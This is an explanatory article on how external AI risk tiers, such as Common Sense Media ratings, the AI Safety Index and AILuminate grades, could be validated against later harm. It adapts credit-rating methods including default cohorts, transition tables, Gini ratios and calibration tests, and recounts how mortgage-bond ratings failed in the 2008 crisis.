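# Checking external AI risk ratings against what the rated models later did

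## What an AI risk tier claims, and what it would mean to validate it

An AI risk tier is a category on an ordered scale, such as low, high and unacceptable, or A to F, that an evaluator gives to an AI model, a product built on one, or the company behind it. Several organisations outside the AI developers, called external or third-party evaluators, now issue such tiers for parents, schools, policymakers and companies that buy software. Few of these readers could test a chatbot themselves.

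People who consult a tier will naturally take it as a forecast that products in a worse tier will go on to do more harm. Validating the tiers means checking that forecast against what happened afterwards. Credit rating agencies do this by comparing the grades they gave borrowers with the defaults that followed. This has barely begun for AI, partly because evaluators mostly word their tiers so that no event could contradict them.

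### Who issues tiers, and for what

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, rates AI products that children and teenagers use. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that researchers pose as curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers in conversations with the product, often repeating a prompt because the answers vary. They then rate the product Minimal, Low, Moderate, High or Unacceptable, using a grid that combines the likelihood of a harm, in five steps from "unlikely" to "expected", with its consequence, from "negligible" to "severe". A severe harm puts a product in High even if the harm is unlikely, and in Unacceptable if it is any more likely. The organisation adds that the final rating is a matter of expert judgement and "not the mechanical output of a formula". The results on its *Youth AI Safety Institute* page include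 Unacceptable for Meta AI, High for ChatGPT 5 and Google's Gemini with teen protections, and Moderate for AI teacher assistants.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used it to assign letter grades in six domains. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Much of the evidence concerns the companies' conduct around their models, such as having whistleblowing policies or signing voluntary codes. In *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the trade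 publication eWeek warned buyers not to treat the scores as certifying how a given model behaves in use.

The nonprofit SaferAI produces a narrower company rating. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria, with results from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. They caution that written commitments may not reflect practice. A company with a low score could release a harmless product, and the score would still correctly describe its documents.

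AILuminate rates individual chatbots, either bare models or models with safety filters around them. Its publisher is MLCommons, an industry association that began with speed tests for AI computing. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain, the test puts 12,000 confidential prompts to the chatbot, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A group of language models then marks every answer as violating the rules or not. The score S is the percentage of violating answers. For most grades MLCommons divides S by the score of a reference system, which gives a ratio S*:

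| Grade | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 up to 3 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and publicly available weights, and using the worse of their scores. It still publishes the same cut-offs.

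Developers also sort their own models into levels, which are easy to confuse with external risk tiers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as capability that could open unprecedented new ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. These levels describe what a model could do without safeguards, and OpenAI uses them to decide when safeguards are needed. A High rating can therefore be correct even if the model causes no harm, because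 the safeguards may have worked. Common Sense Media, by contrast, tests products with their teen protections switched on where it can. Its tiers therefore concern residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, and can fairly be compared with later harm.

### Why events cannot yet contradict most tiers

A forecast can be proved wrong only if it states a probability, a period of time and a definition of the event. Common Sense Media comes closest, since its grid combines likelihood with consequence. But it doesn't attach numbers or units to "infrequent" or "probable", so "infrequent" could mean once in a thousand conversations or once a year among a thousand children. If few harmful incidents involving Meta AI occurred in 2027, nobody could show that "Unacceptable" had been the wrong tier. The organisation does publish one figure, a requirement that products detect at least 95% of clear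 disclosures of a crisis, but this is a pass mark for a test and doesn't estimate how many children will be harmed.

The company grades are less like forecasts. When the Future of Life Institute's panel gives a company an F, it judges the company's practices without predicting how often harm will occur or by when.

AILuminate does report a percentage, but it is based on prompts that contractors wrote to provoke bad answers. Ghosh and colleagues use the OECD's definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, while risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. By those definitions AILuminate measures hazards, and they write that their taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". The results page, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, similarly warns that the tests "only have negative predictive power",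 meaning that a bad result exposes a weakness but a good one does not establish safety. If "weakness" means something that hurts people in ordinary use, even this modest claim includes a forecast that would need its own check.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

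They also show how far a test score can sit from the frequency of harmful answers in use. Their correction multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that are of that kind:

implied frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

For Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Haiku, the refusal rates came from one benchmark and the prevalence from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times higher for sexual content, and sexual requests were more than a hundred times as common. With these inputs, the formula gives one unrefused self-harm request in about 90,000 queries and one unrefused sexual request in about 110, which makes the latter about 800 times as frequent. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content,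 which does not follow from its own inputs.) An unrefused request is not an injury, but the calculation does show that a score on a fixed set of prompts implies very little without the exposure, which is the amount of use over which one counts failures.

### One tier as a testable claim

Common Sense Media judged four major chatbot platforms an unacceptable risk for supporting teenagers' mental health. Its grounds, according to CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health* (CSBA is the California School Boards Association), were that harm was too likely and its consequences too grave. Here is the same judgement as a claim that could turn out false, with figures invented for illustration:

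> In the twelve months after the rating date, teenagers' conversations about mental health with chatbots in the Unacceptable tier will lead to at least 20 incidents per million conversations, compared with fewer than 2 for chatbots in the Moderate tier. An incident is a case of self-harm, a suicide attempt or a death to which the chatbot contributed, as judged by two clinicians who read the transcript without knowing the tier.

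If the Unacceptable group then handled ten million such conversations and 30 incidents followed, the rate would be 3 per million and the claim would be wrong.

An incident is an event in which an AI system in use caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a chatbot overlooks a plain statement of suicidal intent and a friend steps in. Some writers use "incident" for both. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), for example, includes events that "did or could have caused harm". That makes sense for a reporting system, because people should learn from near misses too. It is better to count the two separately for validation, because the number of recorded near misses depends heavily on how hard people look for them. Exposure is the amount of use, measured here in millions of conversations.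 Without adjusting for it, the most popular chatbot would look the most dangerous simply because more people use it. The chatbots that hold a given tier on the start date form a cohort, which the evaluator follows for the full period, including any that do badly and disappear from the market.

Even if an evaluator intends a tier only as advice to parents, it implies a forecast, since advice to avoid a product makes sense only if the product is more dangerous than the alternatives. A more serious objection is that a company may repair its product after a bad rating, and the forecast then fails because the product improved. One can tie the claim to the version that the evaluator tested and stop observing when the version changes, but the observation periods may then be very short. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that changes to a model, its software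 or its users can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

### Discrimination, calibration and stability

Suppose an evaluator places ten chatbots in a Low tier and ten in a High tier, and forecasts one incident per million conversations for the Low group and ten for the High group. Over the next year, each chatbot handles a million conversations. The Low group causes 40 incidents, or 4 per million conversations, and the High group causes 400, or 40 per million.

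This evaluator has good discrimination, which is a rating's ability to rank items that later fail below those that do not. A parent who picked from the Low group ran a tenth of the risk of one who picked from the other group. Credit analysts measure discrimination with the Gini ratio. Calibration is the match between the failure rate a tier implies and the rate later observed. The evaluator's calibration is poor, because both groups did four times as much harm as forecast. A second evaluator who put all twenty chatbots in one tier and forecast 22 incidents per million would be perfectly calibrated, but the rating wouldn't help a parent choose between them.

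Someone choosing between two products needs discrimination, meaning that harm is more frequent in the higher-risk tiers. An insurer setting a premium, or a regulator deciding whether the safest tier is safe enough, also needs calibration, meaning that harm occurs at the rate stated for each tier. Existing tiers don't state rates, so they can be tested only for discrimination.

Stability over time means that a tier keeps its meaning from one year to the next. Common Sense Media rated the teen version of Gemini "low risk" in August 2024, according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024). It later rated Gemini with teen protections High. The product may have become worse, the evaluator may have become stricter, or the first rating may have been a mistake. Only a record of harm under each rating could help distinguish these explanations. Company grades also change quickly. Five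 of the eight companies in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index changed grade.

Some drift in AILuminate's grades is by design. If a chatbot and the reference system both give violating answers to 2% of prompts, the chatbot's ratio is 1 and its grade is Good. If a better reference system then scores 1%, the same chatbot with the same answers has a ratio of 2 and drops to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and want it to raise the standard over time. This is a reasonable way to encourage progress, but it means that researchers cannot pool systems graded Good in different years as if they carried the same risk. Ghosh and colleagues also report that errors by the automatic markers can leave a result with an error band that spans several grades.

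### Validation, audit and agreement

Auditing differs from validation. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a rigorous outside check of whether what developers say about safety and security is true, and whether the way they build and run their systems meets the standards that apply. An auditor could also examine an evaluator such as MLCommons, and confirm that it sent the right prompts, counted the violations correctly and applied its cut-offs. The ratings could pass such an audit even if systems rated Poor went on to do no more harm than those rated Good.

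Whether raters agree with each other is a separate question. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) measures agreement in two ways when people and language models classify incidents. One is the share of cases in which two raters choose the same category. The other is quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so ratings three levels apart count nine times as much as ratings one level apart. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

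High agreement between raters is hard to reach in this field. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One had run repeated training sessions and rounds of annotation because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Agreement is worth this effort because tiers that depend on who did the rating cannot predict much. But another interviewee called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". This seems right, since two raters with the same training can agree on every case and both assess the wrong thing.

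The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study that covered more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

As of early December 2026, no external evaluator appears to publish incident rates by tier. Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and MLCommons all publish their ratings and a good deal about their methods, but none appears to publish the table needed to validate them. That table would show, for each tier, how many products or companies held it on a certain date, how much use followed, and how many incidents occurred.

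## How credit rating agencies compare grades with defaults

Such a table has existed for company debt for decades. Every year the large credit rating agencies publish how many borrowers held each grade on a certain date and how many of them later defaulted. The agencies call these borrowers issuers, because they issue bonds. S&P Global Ratings, one of the three largest agencies, grades companies and governments from AAA at the top to C near the bottom, and uses D for default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into three. Grades of BBB- and above are called investment grade, and grades of BB+ and below are called speculative grade.

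Credit grades are defined in words. In its rating definitions, S&P Global Ratings (2025) describes an AAA borrower's capacity to meet its commitments as "extremely strong". In this respect, a credit grade is no more precise than an AI risk tier. Default rates are calculated afterwards by counting defaults, and they depend on several rules that someone has to set before the count begins.

### What counts as a default

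*Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) describes how S&P defines default. An issuer defaults when it first misses a payment on any financial obligation, whether or not S&P rates that obligation. S&P makes exceptions for late interest payments made within the agreed grace period and for payments under genuine commercial dispute. It does count distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower gets its creditors to accept new terms worth materially less than the original promise.

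Default counts depend heavily on whether they include distressed exchanges. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) reports 145 defaults in 2024, of which 59.3% were distressed exchanges, 22.1% were bankruptcy filings and 18.6% were missed payments. Without the exchanges, the total would have been 59. The gap is similar in private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies. Alternative Credit Investor's *Rise in distressed restructurings may have ‘deferred’ private credit stress* (2026) puts the default rate there at 1.6% without distressed exchanges and 4.7% with them. Either definition is defensible, but an agency that could choose between them after seeing the defaults could make its grades look up to three times safer.

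A count of defaults also does not measure how much creditors lost, which agencies study separately. Sheridan describes AxsessToday, an unrated Australian company that defaulted in late 2018. Holders of its secured bonds got all their capital back, while holders of its unsecured bonds got about 34%.

Rating agencies also need a rule for borrowers that default more than once. S&P treats an issuer that emerges from default as a new entity with a new first rating, so the cinema chain AMC Entertainment appears three times in the list for 2024. Repeat defaulters accounted for half of all defaults in the first two months of 2026, according to S&P Global Ratings' *This Week In Credit* (2026).

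### Following a cohort

S&P takes every issuer that has a rating on 1 January, notes its grade, and counts the defaults in each grade over the following years. An issuer stays in its original cohort even if its grade later changes. S&P calls such a cohort a static pool. The table shows two of these cohorts, with default rates calculated from S&P's counts.

| Grade | Issuers, 1 Jan 2024 | Defaults in 2024 | Rate | Issuers, 1 Jan 2020 | Defaults 2020–2024 | Rate |
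| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | 7 | 0 | 0% | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| AA | 285 | 0 | 0% | 324 | 0 | 0% |
| A | 1,399 | 0 | 0% | 1,431 | 0 | 0% |
| BBB | 1,848 | 1 | 0.05% | 1,823 | 10 | 0.5% |
| BB | 1,190 | 2 | 0.2% | 1,283 | 43 | 3.4% |
| B | 1,744 | 30 | 1.7% | 2,056 | 222 | 10.8% |
| CCC/C | 342 | 97 | 28.4% | 236 | 151 | 64.0% |

All but one of the 130 defaulters in the 2024 cohort were rated speculative grade on 1 January. Three-quarters of them came from the CCC/C category, which held only 5% of the issuers.

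The other 15 defaults of 2024 fall outside the cohort because those issuers had no rating on 1 January. Seven were defaulting for a second or third time that year, two had received their first rating after the start date, and six had lost an earlier rating.

The choice of start date can determine which rating a default counts against. The Swedish property company Samhällsbyggnadsbolaget held an investment-grade rating of BBB- a year before its default in March 2024. By 1 January 2024 it had dropped to speculative grade, so in the January cohort its default counts against speculative grade. Similarly, Sheridan reports from S&P's study of 2025 that no issuer defaulted while it was investment grade, but one defaulter had been investment grade a year earlier.

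### Withdrawn ratings and cumulative rates

About 6% of the issuers in the 2024 cohort lost their rating during the year without defaulting. This can happen for harmless reasons, such as a merger or the repayment of bonds, but sometimes the company is in trouble. S&P tries to keep tracking these issuers, and 14.8% of the defaults in its records came from issuers that no longer had a rating. The American retailer Big Lots, for example, received a BBB rating in 1997 and had none when it filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. S&P leaves this default out of the one-year rate for 2024 but counts it in the longer-period rates for earlier cohorts that included Big Lots.

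An analyst who cannot track issuers after they lose their ratings has to make an assumption about how many of them default. Suppose a grade has 100 issuers. In the first year 10 default, and at the end of it another 30 lose their ratings. In the second year 6 of the remaining 60 default. If the analyst keeps the 30 in the denominator, the two-year default rate is 16 out of 100, or 16%. This assumes that none of the 30 defaulted. If the analyst removes them after the first year, the default rate is 10% in each year. The chance of surviving both years is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the two-year default rate is 19%. This assumes that the 30 would have defaulted at the same rate as the issuers that stayed. If they left because they were failing, even 19% is too low. An evaluator of chatbots would face the same difficulty whenever a company quietly withdrew a product after complaints.

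The same calculation works for any number of years. If m₁ is the share of issuers that default in the first year, m₂ the share of the survivors that default in the second, and so on, then

cumulative default rate over T years = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − m_T)

S&P Global derives its published averages from yearly rates of this kind for all its cohorts since 1981, according to its investor factbook. Sheridan reports that in the study of 2025 defaults, the average five-year default rate was 0.41% for A- and 2.31% for BBB-, the lowest investment grade. KBRA, a smaller agency, follows issuers and securities over one, three, five and ten years in its *Global Cumulative Default Rate Study* (2026). Over ten years, those with speculative grades defaulted at nearly 18 times the rate of those with investment grades.

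Average default rates are harder to interpret for the highest grade. Since at least 1981, no company has defaulted in a year that it began with an AAA rating, and fewer than ten companies now hold that rating. Yet S&P Global gives a five-year default rate of 0.34% for AAA companies up to 2024, only slightly lower than the rate for A- companies. Those defaults must come from a handful of companies that lost the AAA rating first. Each can count several times in the average, because a company that held AAA for five years belongs to five overlapping cohorts. Grades with almost no defaults need separate methods, which a later section describes.

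### The table of moves between grades

A cohort study ignores changes in the grade between the start date and the default. Agencies record these in a transition table, which has a row for each starting grade and a column for each grade at the end of the period, plus columns for default and withdrawal. Each cell gives the share of issuers that made that move. In summary, S&P's table for 2024 would show 76.6% of issuers with an unchanged grade, 9.6% with a higher one, 5.8% with a lower one, 6.0% withdrawn and 1.9% in default. KBRA's *Global Rating Stability and Transition Study* tracks the same changes in KBRA's ratings, the highest of which has been especially stable.

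Here is an invented one-year table for an agency that has only three grades and no withdrawals:

| Grade at start | A at end | B at end | C at end | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| B | 5% | 85% | 8% | 2% |
| C | 0% | 10% | 70% | 20% |

An issuer in grade A has a 0.5% chance of defaulting in the first year. In the second year, it could default after staying in A (0.90 × 0.005 = 0.45%), falling to B (0.08 × 0.02 = 0.16%) or falling to C (0.015 × 0.20 = 0.30%). Adding these to the first-year figure gives a 1.41% chance of default over two years. About a third of that risk comes from issuers that are downgraded before they default, so an investor who buys a ten-year bond needs to know how often issuers are downgraded as well as how often they default.

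This shortcut assumes that an issuer's history doesn't matter, so that a company that has just fallen to B is as safe as one that has been there for years. That is doubtful, because most defaulters are downgraded in steps. The median defaulter in S&P's records was at B+ seven years before default, at B- nine months before and at CCC about a month before. Following the cohort directly avoids the assumption but takes two years.

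Transition tables are also a check on agencies that react late. An agency could cut every failing company to CCC in December, then point out the next year how many defaulters had held CCC on 1 January. Its one-year default rates would look excellent, but a lender who had relied on its grades three years earlier would have gained very little from them.

### The Gini ratio, step by step

A table of default rates by grade usually shows whether the grades are in the right order. To compare years or agencies, analysts condense the table into one number, the Gini ratio, which measures discrimination, meaning how well the grades separate borrowers that default from those that don't.

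Suppose grades A, B and C hold 400, 400 and 200 issuers, and 2, 8 and 40 of them default within a year. An analyst ranks all 1,000 issuers from the worst grade to the best and plots a curve, with the cumulative share of issuers on the horizontal axis and the cumulative share of the 50 defaults on the vertical axis. Grade C contains 20% of the issuers and 80% of the defaults, so the curve rises in a straight line from the origin to (0.2, 0.8). Adding grade B takes it to (0.6, 0.96), and adding grade A takes it to (1, 1).

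| Grade | Issuers | Defaults | Share of issuers so far | Share of defaults so far | Area under this stretch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| B | 400 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.352 |
| A | 400 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.392 |

The area under the curve is 0.824. If the grades had nothing to do with default, each 10% of the issuers would contain about 10% of the defaults, and the curve would be a diagonal with an area of 0.5 beneath it. The grades therefore gain 0.324 over chance. A perfect ordering would put the 50 defaulters at the very front of the line. Its curve would reach the top after 5% of the issuers and have an area of 0.975, which is a gain of 0.475. The Gini ratio is the actual gain divided by the perfect one:

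0.324 ÷ 0.475 ≈ 0.68

If we pick one issuer that defaulted and one that survived, both at random, the defaulter in this example has the worse grade 73.2% of the time and the better grade 5.0% of the time. Otherwise their grades are the same. The Gini ratio is the difference between these two percentages, 68.2%.

An agency with only a few grades cannot reach a ratio of 1, because issuers in the same grade are tied. Even if all 50 defaults had fallen in grade C, the ratio would have been 0.84, since the other 150 issuers in that grade survived with the same rating. The same limit applies to AI ratings, which usually have about five tiers.

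If the number of defaults in each grade doubles, to 4, 16 and 80, each grade is twice as risky as before. The curve doesn't move, because grade C still contains 80% of the defaults and grades B and C together still contain 96%. But the perfect curve now reaches the top only after 10% of issuers, because 100 of the 1,000 default. The best possible gain therefore falls to 0.45, and the Gini ratio becomes 0.324 ÷ 0.45 = 0.72. The agency's score has risen even though twice as many issuers defaulted. The ratio measures only discrimination, so calibration needs a separate test.

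S&P's one-year Gini ratio for 2024 was 89.4%, well above the long-run average, largely because so many of the defaulters were already rated CCC/C. Applying the calculation above to the seven broad categories for 2024 gives 87.5%. Most of the difference is probably because S&P's figure uses the finer grades with plus and minus signs.

The averages for 1981–2024 fall as the period gets longer:

| Group | One year | Three years | Five years | Seven years |
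| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All companies | 82.9% | 75.1% | 71.7% | 69.2% |
| Financial | 80.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 59.7% |
| Nonfinancial | 80.7% | 71.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% |

A rating system's Gini ratio is meaningless without its time horizon, because the ratio falls as the horizon gets longer. Forecasts naturally get worse the further ahead they look, and a seven-year ratio of 69% is still far better than guessing.

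In the table, the ratio for all companies is higher than the ratio for either half. Banks and insurers tend to have good grades and seldom default. When S&P pools them with industrial companies, many pairs consist of a failed manufacturer with a poor grade and a healthy bank with a good one, and these pairs are easy to rank correctly. The ratio therefore depends on the mix of issuers as well as the agency's skill. In emerging markets, where the pool is narrower, S&P Global Ratings reports a one-year ratio of 76.8%. An AI evaluator could raise its own ratio in the same way, by rating many obviously harmless products along with the chatbots people need to choose between.

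### Testing whether the rates were right

A calibration test needs a stated default rate for each grade. Suppose the agency in the example had forecast the original rates exactly (0.5% for A, 2% for B and 20% for C), but the actual rates were then twice as high.

The binomial test takes one grade at a time. It gives the probability of seeing at least d defaults among n issuers if each has the stated probability p of defaulting and they do so independently:

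P(at least d) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = d to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k issuers out of n. If the result is very small, say below 5%, the analyst concludes that the stated rate was too low.

| Grade | Defaults forecast | Defaults observed | Probability of at least this many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 4 | about 14% |
| B | 8 | 16 | under 1% |
| C | 40 | 80 | practically zero |

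The test detects the error in grades B and C but not in A, although the forecast was wrong by the same factor in all three, because four defaults in A instead of two could easily be bad luck. For safe grades, the test has little power unless the cohort is very large. It can also produce false alarms. An agency that tests each of its 17 grades at the 5% level every year should expect nearly one failure a year even if all its rates are correct.

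The Brier score summarizes the forecasts for all the grades in one number. It is the average, across issuers, of the squared difference between the forecast probability of default and the outcome, which is 1 if the issuer defaulted and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the example, the score is 0.042 when the forecasts are right and 0.075 after the defaults double.

Bad calibration explains only part of the increase. If the agency had foreseen the doubling and stated 1%, 4% and 40%, its score would still have been 0.067, because defaults are harder to predict when the rate is near 40% than when it is near 20%. The remaining 0.008 is due to the wrong rates, and nearly all of that comes from grade C. An error of half a percentage point in grade A adds almost nothing once it is squared. The Brier score is therefore close to useless for a reader whose main concern is whether the safest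 grade is really safe, unless the analyst splits it up in this way.

A deeper problem is that defaults are not independent, because companies fail together in recessions. The yearly default rate for S&P's grade B was 0.25% in 2007, 4.09% in 2008, 10.87% in 2009 and 0.86% in 2010. Over the whole record, the rate averages 2.93%, with a standard deviation of 3.21 percentage points. If issuers defaulted independently at a constant rate, the standard deviation would be about 0.4 points for a cohort as large as that of 2024, and 1.2 points for a cohort of 200.

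The effect on the binomial test is severe. With n issuers and a correlation of ρ between the defaults of any two of them, the variance of the number of defaults is

n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

If the 400 issuers in grade B default independently, the standard deviation is 2.8 defaults. A correlation of just 0.01 between issuers raises it to about 6.3. The 16 defaults are then only 1.3 standard deviations above the forecast of 8, rather than nearly three, so they are not very surprising. A test that ignores correlation will reject good forecasts in recessions and accept bad ones in booms. Analysts can allow for the correlation or average over many years, but when they average, the useful sample size is closer to the number of economic cycles than to the number of companies. AI products seem likely to have the same problem, because many are built on the same few models and one flaw could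 cause incidents in all of them.

Banks' ratings are easier to test than agencies' because banks, unlike agencies, state a default probability for each borrower. Global Credit Data (2025), a consortium through which banks pool their loan records, finds that observed default rates are typically below the stated probabilities, which reflects the safety margins that regulators require. The exception was investment grade lending during the 2008 financial crisis, when borrowers defaulted more often than the banks had allowed for.

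### What European law accepts as proof

The European Union's 2009 regulation on credit rating agencies turns these ideas into legal duties. It requires agencies to validate their methods against historical experience, including by back-testing, which means checking past ratings against later outcomes. Under Article 7 of Delegated Regulation 447/2012, an agency must have quantitative evidence of its methodology's discriminatory power. It must describe how robust and predictive its ratings have been over appropriate time horizons and across asset classes, and how far its models' assumptions have deviated from actual default and loss rates. It also needs a procedure for dealing with systematic anomalies found in back-testing. The regulation makes allowances where an agency has little quantitative evidence, as with borrowers that rarely default.

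The article leaves open what a satisfactory proof looks like. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the agencies, published guidelines on this in 2016. They separate three properties:

| Property | What the agency has to show | Typical evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminatory power | Its ratings rank issuers by whether they later default | The cumulative curve and its Gini ratio, or an equivalent |
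| Predictive power | Outcomes match what the agency expected of each grade | Expected default rates set against observed ones |
| Historical robustness | The ratings and the population they cover have been reasonably stable | Transition tables and the distribution of issuers over the grades |

An agency could do well on any one of these and badly on the others. The doubling example would pass on discriminatory power but fail on predictive power. If an agency never changed a rating, its grades would be perfectly stable but would become less informative over time. Separate rules require agencies to publish statistics on their past performance, which a later section covers.

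### The objection that ratings are only relative

Moody's, another of the three largest agencies, objected to this approach when ESMA consulted on the guidelines. It argued that its ratings are opinions about relative credit risk, which rank issuers against one another without assigning any of them a probability of default. If so, there is no expected default rate to compare with the observed one, and a test of predictive power checks a claim that the agency never made. S&P similarly describes its ratings as opinions on "the relative likelihood" of default.

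The default record gives this argument some support. The one-year default rate for grade B rose more than fortyfold between 2007 and 2009, so B cannot have meant a fixed probability of default within a year. But the order of the grades held up well. S&P's one-year Gini ratio, averaged across years with equal weight, is 85.7%, with a standard deviation of only 5.3 points. Agencies generally try not to downgrade large numbers of issuers at the start of each recession, which does not hurt an investor choosing between two bonds on the same day.

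However, tests of discrimination still apply despite this objection, because they examine only whether the grades put borrowers in the right order. Agencies also want a grade to mean the same thing for different kinds of borrower, and one can check this without any stated probability. Of the nonfinancial companies that S&P had in grade B on 1 January 2020, 11.5% defaulted within five years, compared with 5.9% of the financial ones. The pandemic hit shops and cinemas harder than banks, so a gap in this one period isn't strong evidence of inconsistent grading, but the same gap over several decades would be. The gap was proportionally far wider for AAA, where S&P Global's five-year default rate is 0.34% for companies and 3.49% for structured finance, the category that includes mortgage bonds.

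People who use ratings also need to know how likely default is at each grade, and regulators have supplied figures where the agencies would not. In its 2006 rules on bank capital, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision gave long-run reference values for default within three years: 0.10% for AAA and AA, 0.25% for A, 1% for BBB, 7.5% for BB and 20% for B. Supervisors use such values to decide how much capital a bank must hold against a loan of each grade. In S&P's cohort of January 2022, the three-year rates were 0.3% for BBB, 1.3% for BB and 6.7% for B, all well below the reference values, though one cohort is weak evidence of a long-run average.

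An agency that dislikes outside benchmarks can derive its own expectations from its published history. If BBB- issuers have defaulted at an average rate of 2.31% over five years, the agency can state a range around that figure, wide enough to allow for recessions, and explain any cohort that falls outside it. This seems a fair compromise because the agency doesn't have to predict the economy, but it needs several decades of default counts, and AI evaluators have no such record.

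## Three kinds of rating that were checked against outcomes: mortgage bonds, cars and software flaws

A rater without a long record can extend a scale that has worked elsewhere, as the credit rating agencies did when they began grading mortgage bonds. It can also choose an outcome common enough to build up a record within a few years, as car-safety organisations did with deaths in crashes and security specialists did with attacks on software. The mortgage grades failed badly in the 2008 crisis, while crash-test ratings have a good record on the whole. Of the two best-known scores for software flaws, one predicts attacks well and the other poorly.

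### Mortgage bonds

To make a mortgage bond, a financial firm buys thousands of home loans, pools them and sells investors the right to the homeowners' payments. It divides the pool into layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after losses have used up everything below it. An agency can therefore give the top tranche an AAA rating even if most of the borrowers are risky. Firms also bought tranches from many pools, combined them and divided the result into new tranches, creating a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage bonds and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US Congress.

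The agencies used the same letter grades for these securities as for companies, but they had much less evidence to base them on. The safety of the top tranche depends almost entirely on how likely many homeowners are to default together. Subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit histories, had become common only in the 1990s, and house prices had mostly risen since then.

Suppose a pool holds 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a defaulted loan is worth nothing. The top tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is about one in 50 million, by the binomial formula.

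Now suppose that each loan has a 3% chance of default if house prices hold up, which they do nine times out of ten, and a 23% chance if they fall. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default overall (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23%). But the top tranche now loses money about 7% of the time, because more than 20 defaults are likely whenever prices fall. An analyst with data only from years of rising prices would see a 3% default rate and no sign that it jumps when prices fall.

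CDOs make the error larger. A CDO might combine 100 tranches from 100 different pools, each absorbing the 11th to the 20th default in its pool. If house prices fall everywhere, these tranches lose 94% of their value on average, at the same time, and the losses reach far into the CDO layers that looked safest. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that officials "thought risk had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated". It also blamed financial firms and rating agencies for treating mathematical models as reliable predictors of risk.

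Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute think tank, compiled the results from figures that Moody's and S&P have to give the US financial regulator. The table, from Mandel (2020) in *Credit Rating Agencies*, shows what happened over ten years to securities that held each grade in 2006.

| Grade in 2006 | Mortgage bonds that defaulted by 2016 | CDOs that defaulted by 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
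| Prime | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

More than a fifth of the mortgage bonds in the top grade defaulted. The grades were miscalibrated, and this shows even in averages over several decades. Over five years, structured finance that S&P Global rated AAA has defaulted about ten times as often as AAA companies, and more often than companies rated BBB-. The issuers paid the agencies, which may have pushed the mortgage grades up, but an agency without that conflict of interest would still have lacked data on a national fall in house prices.

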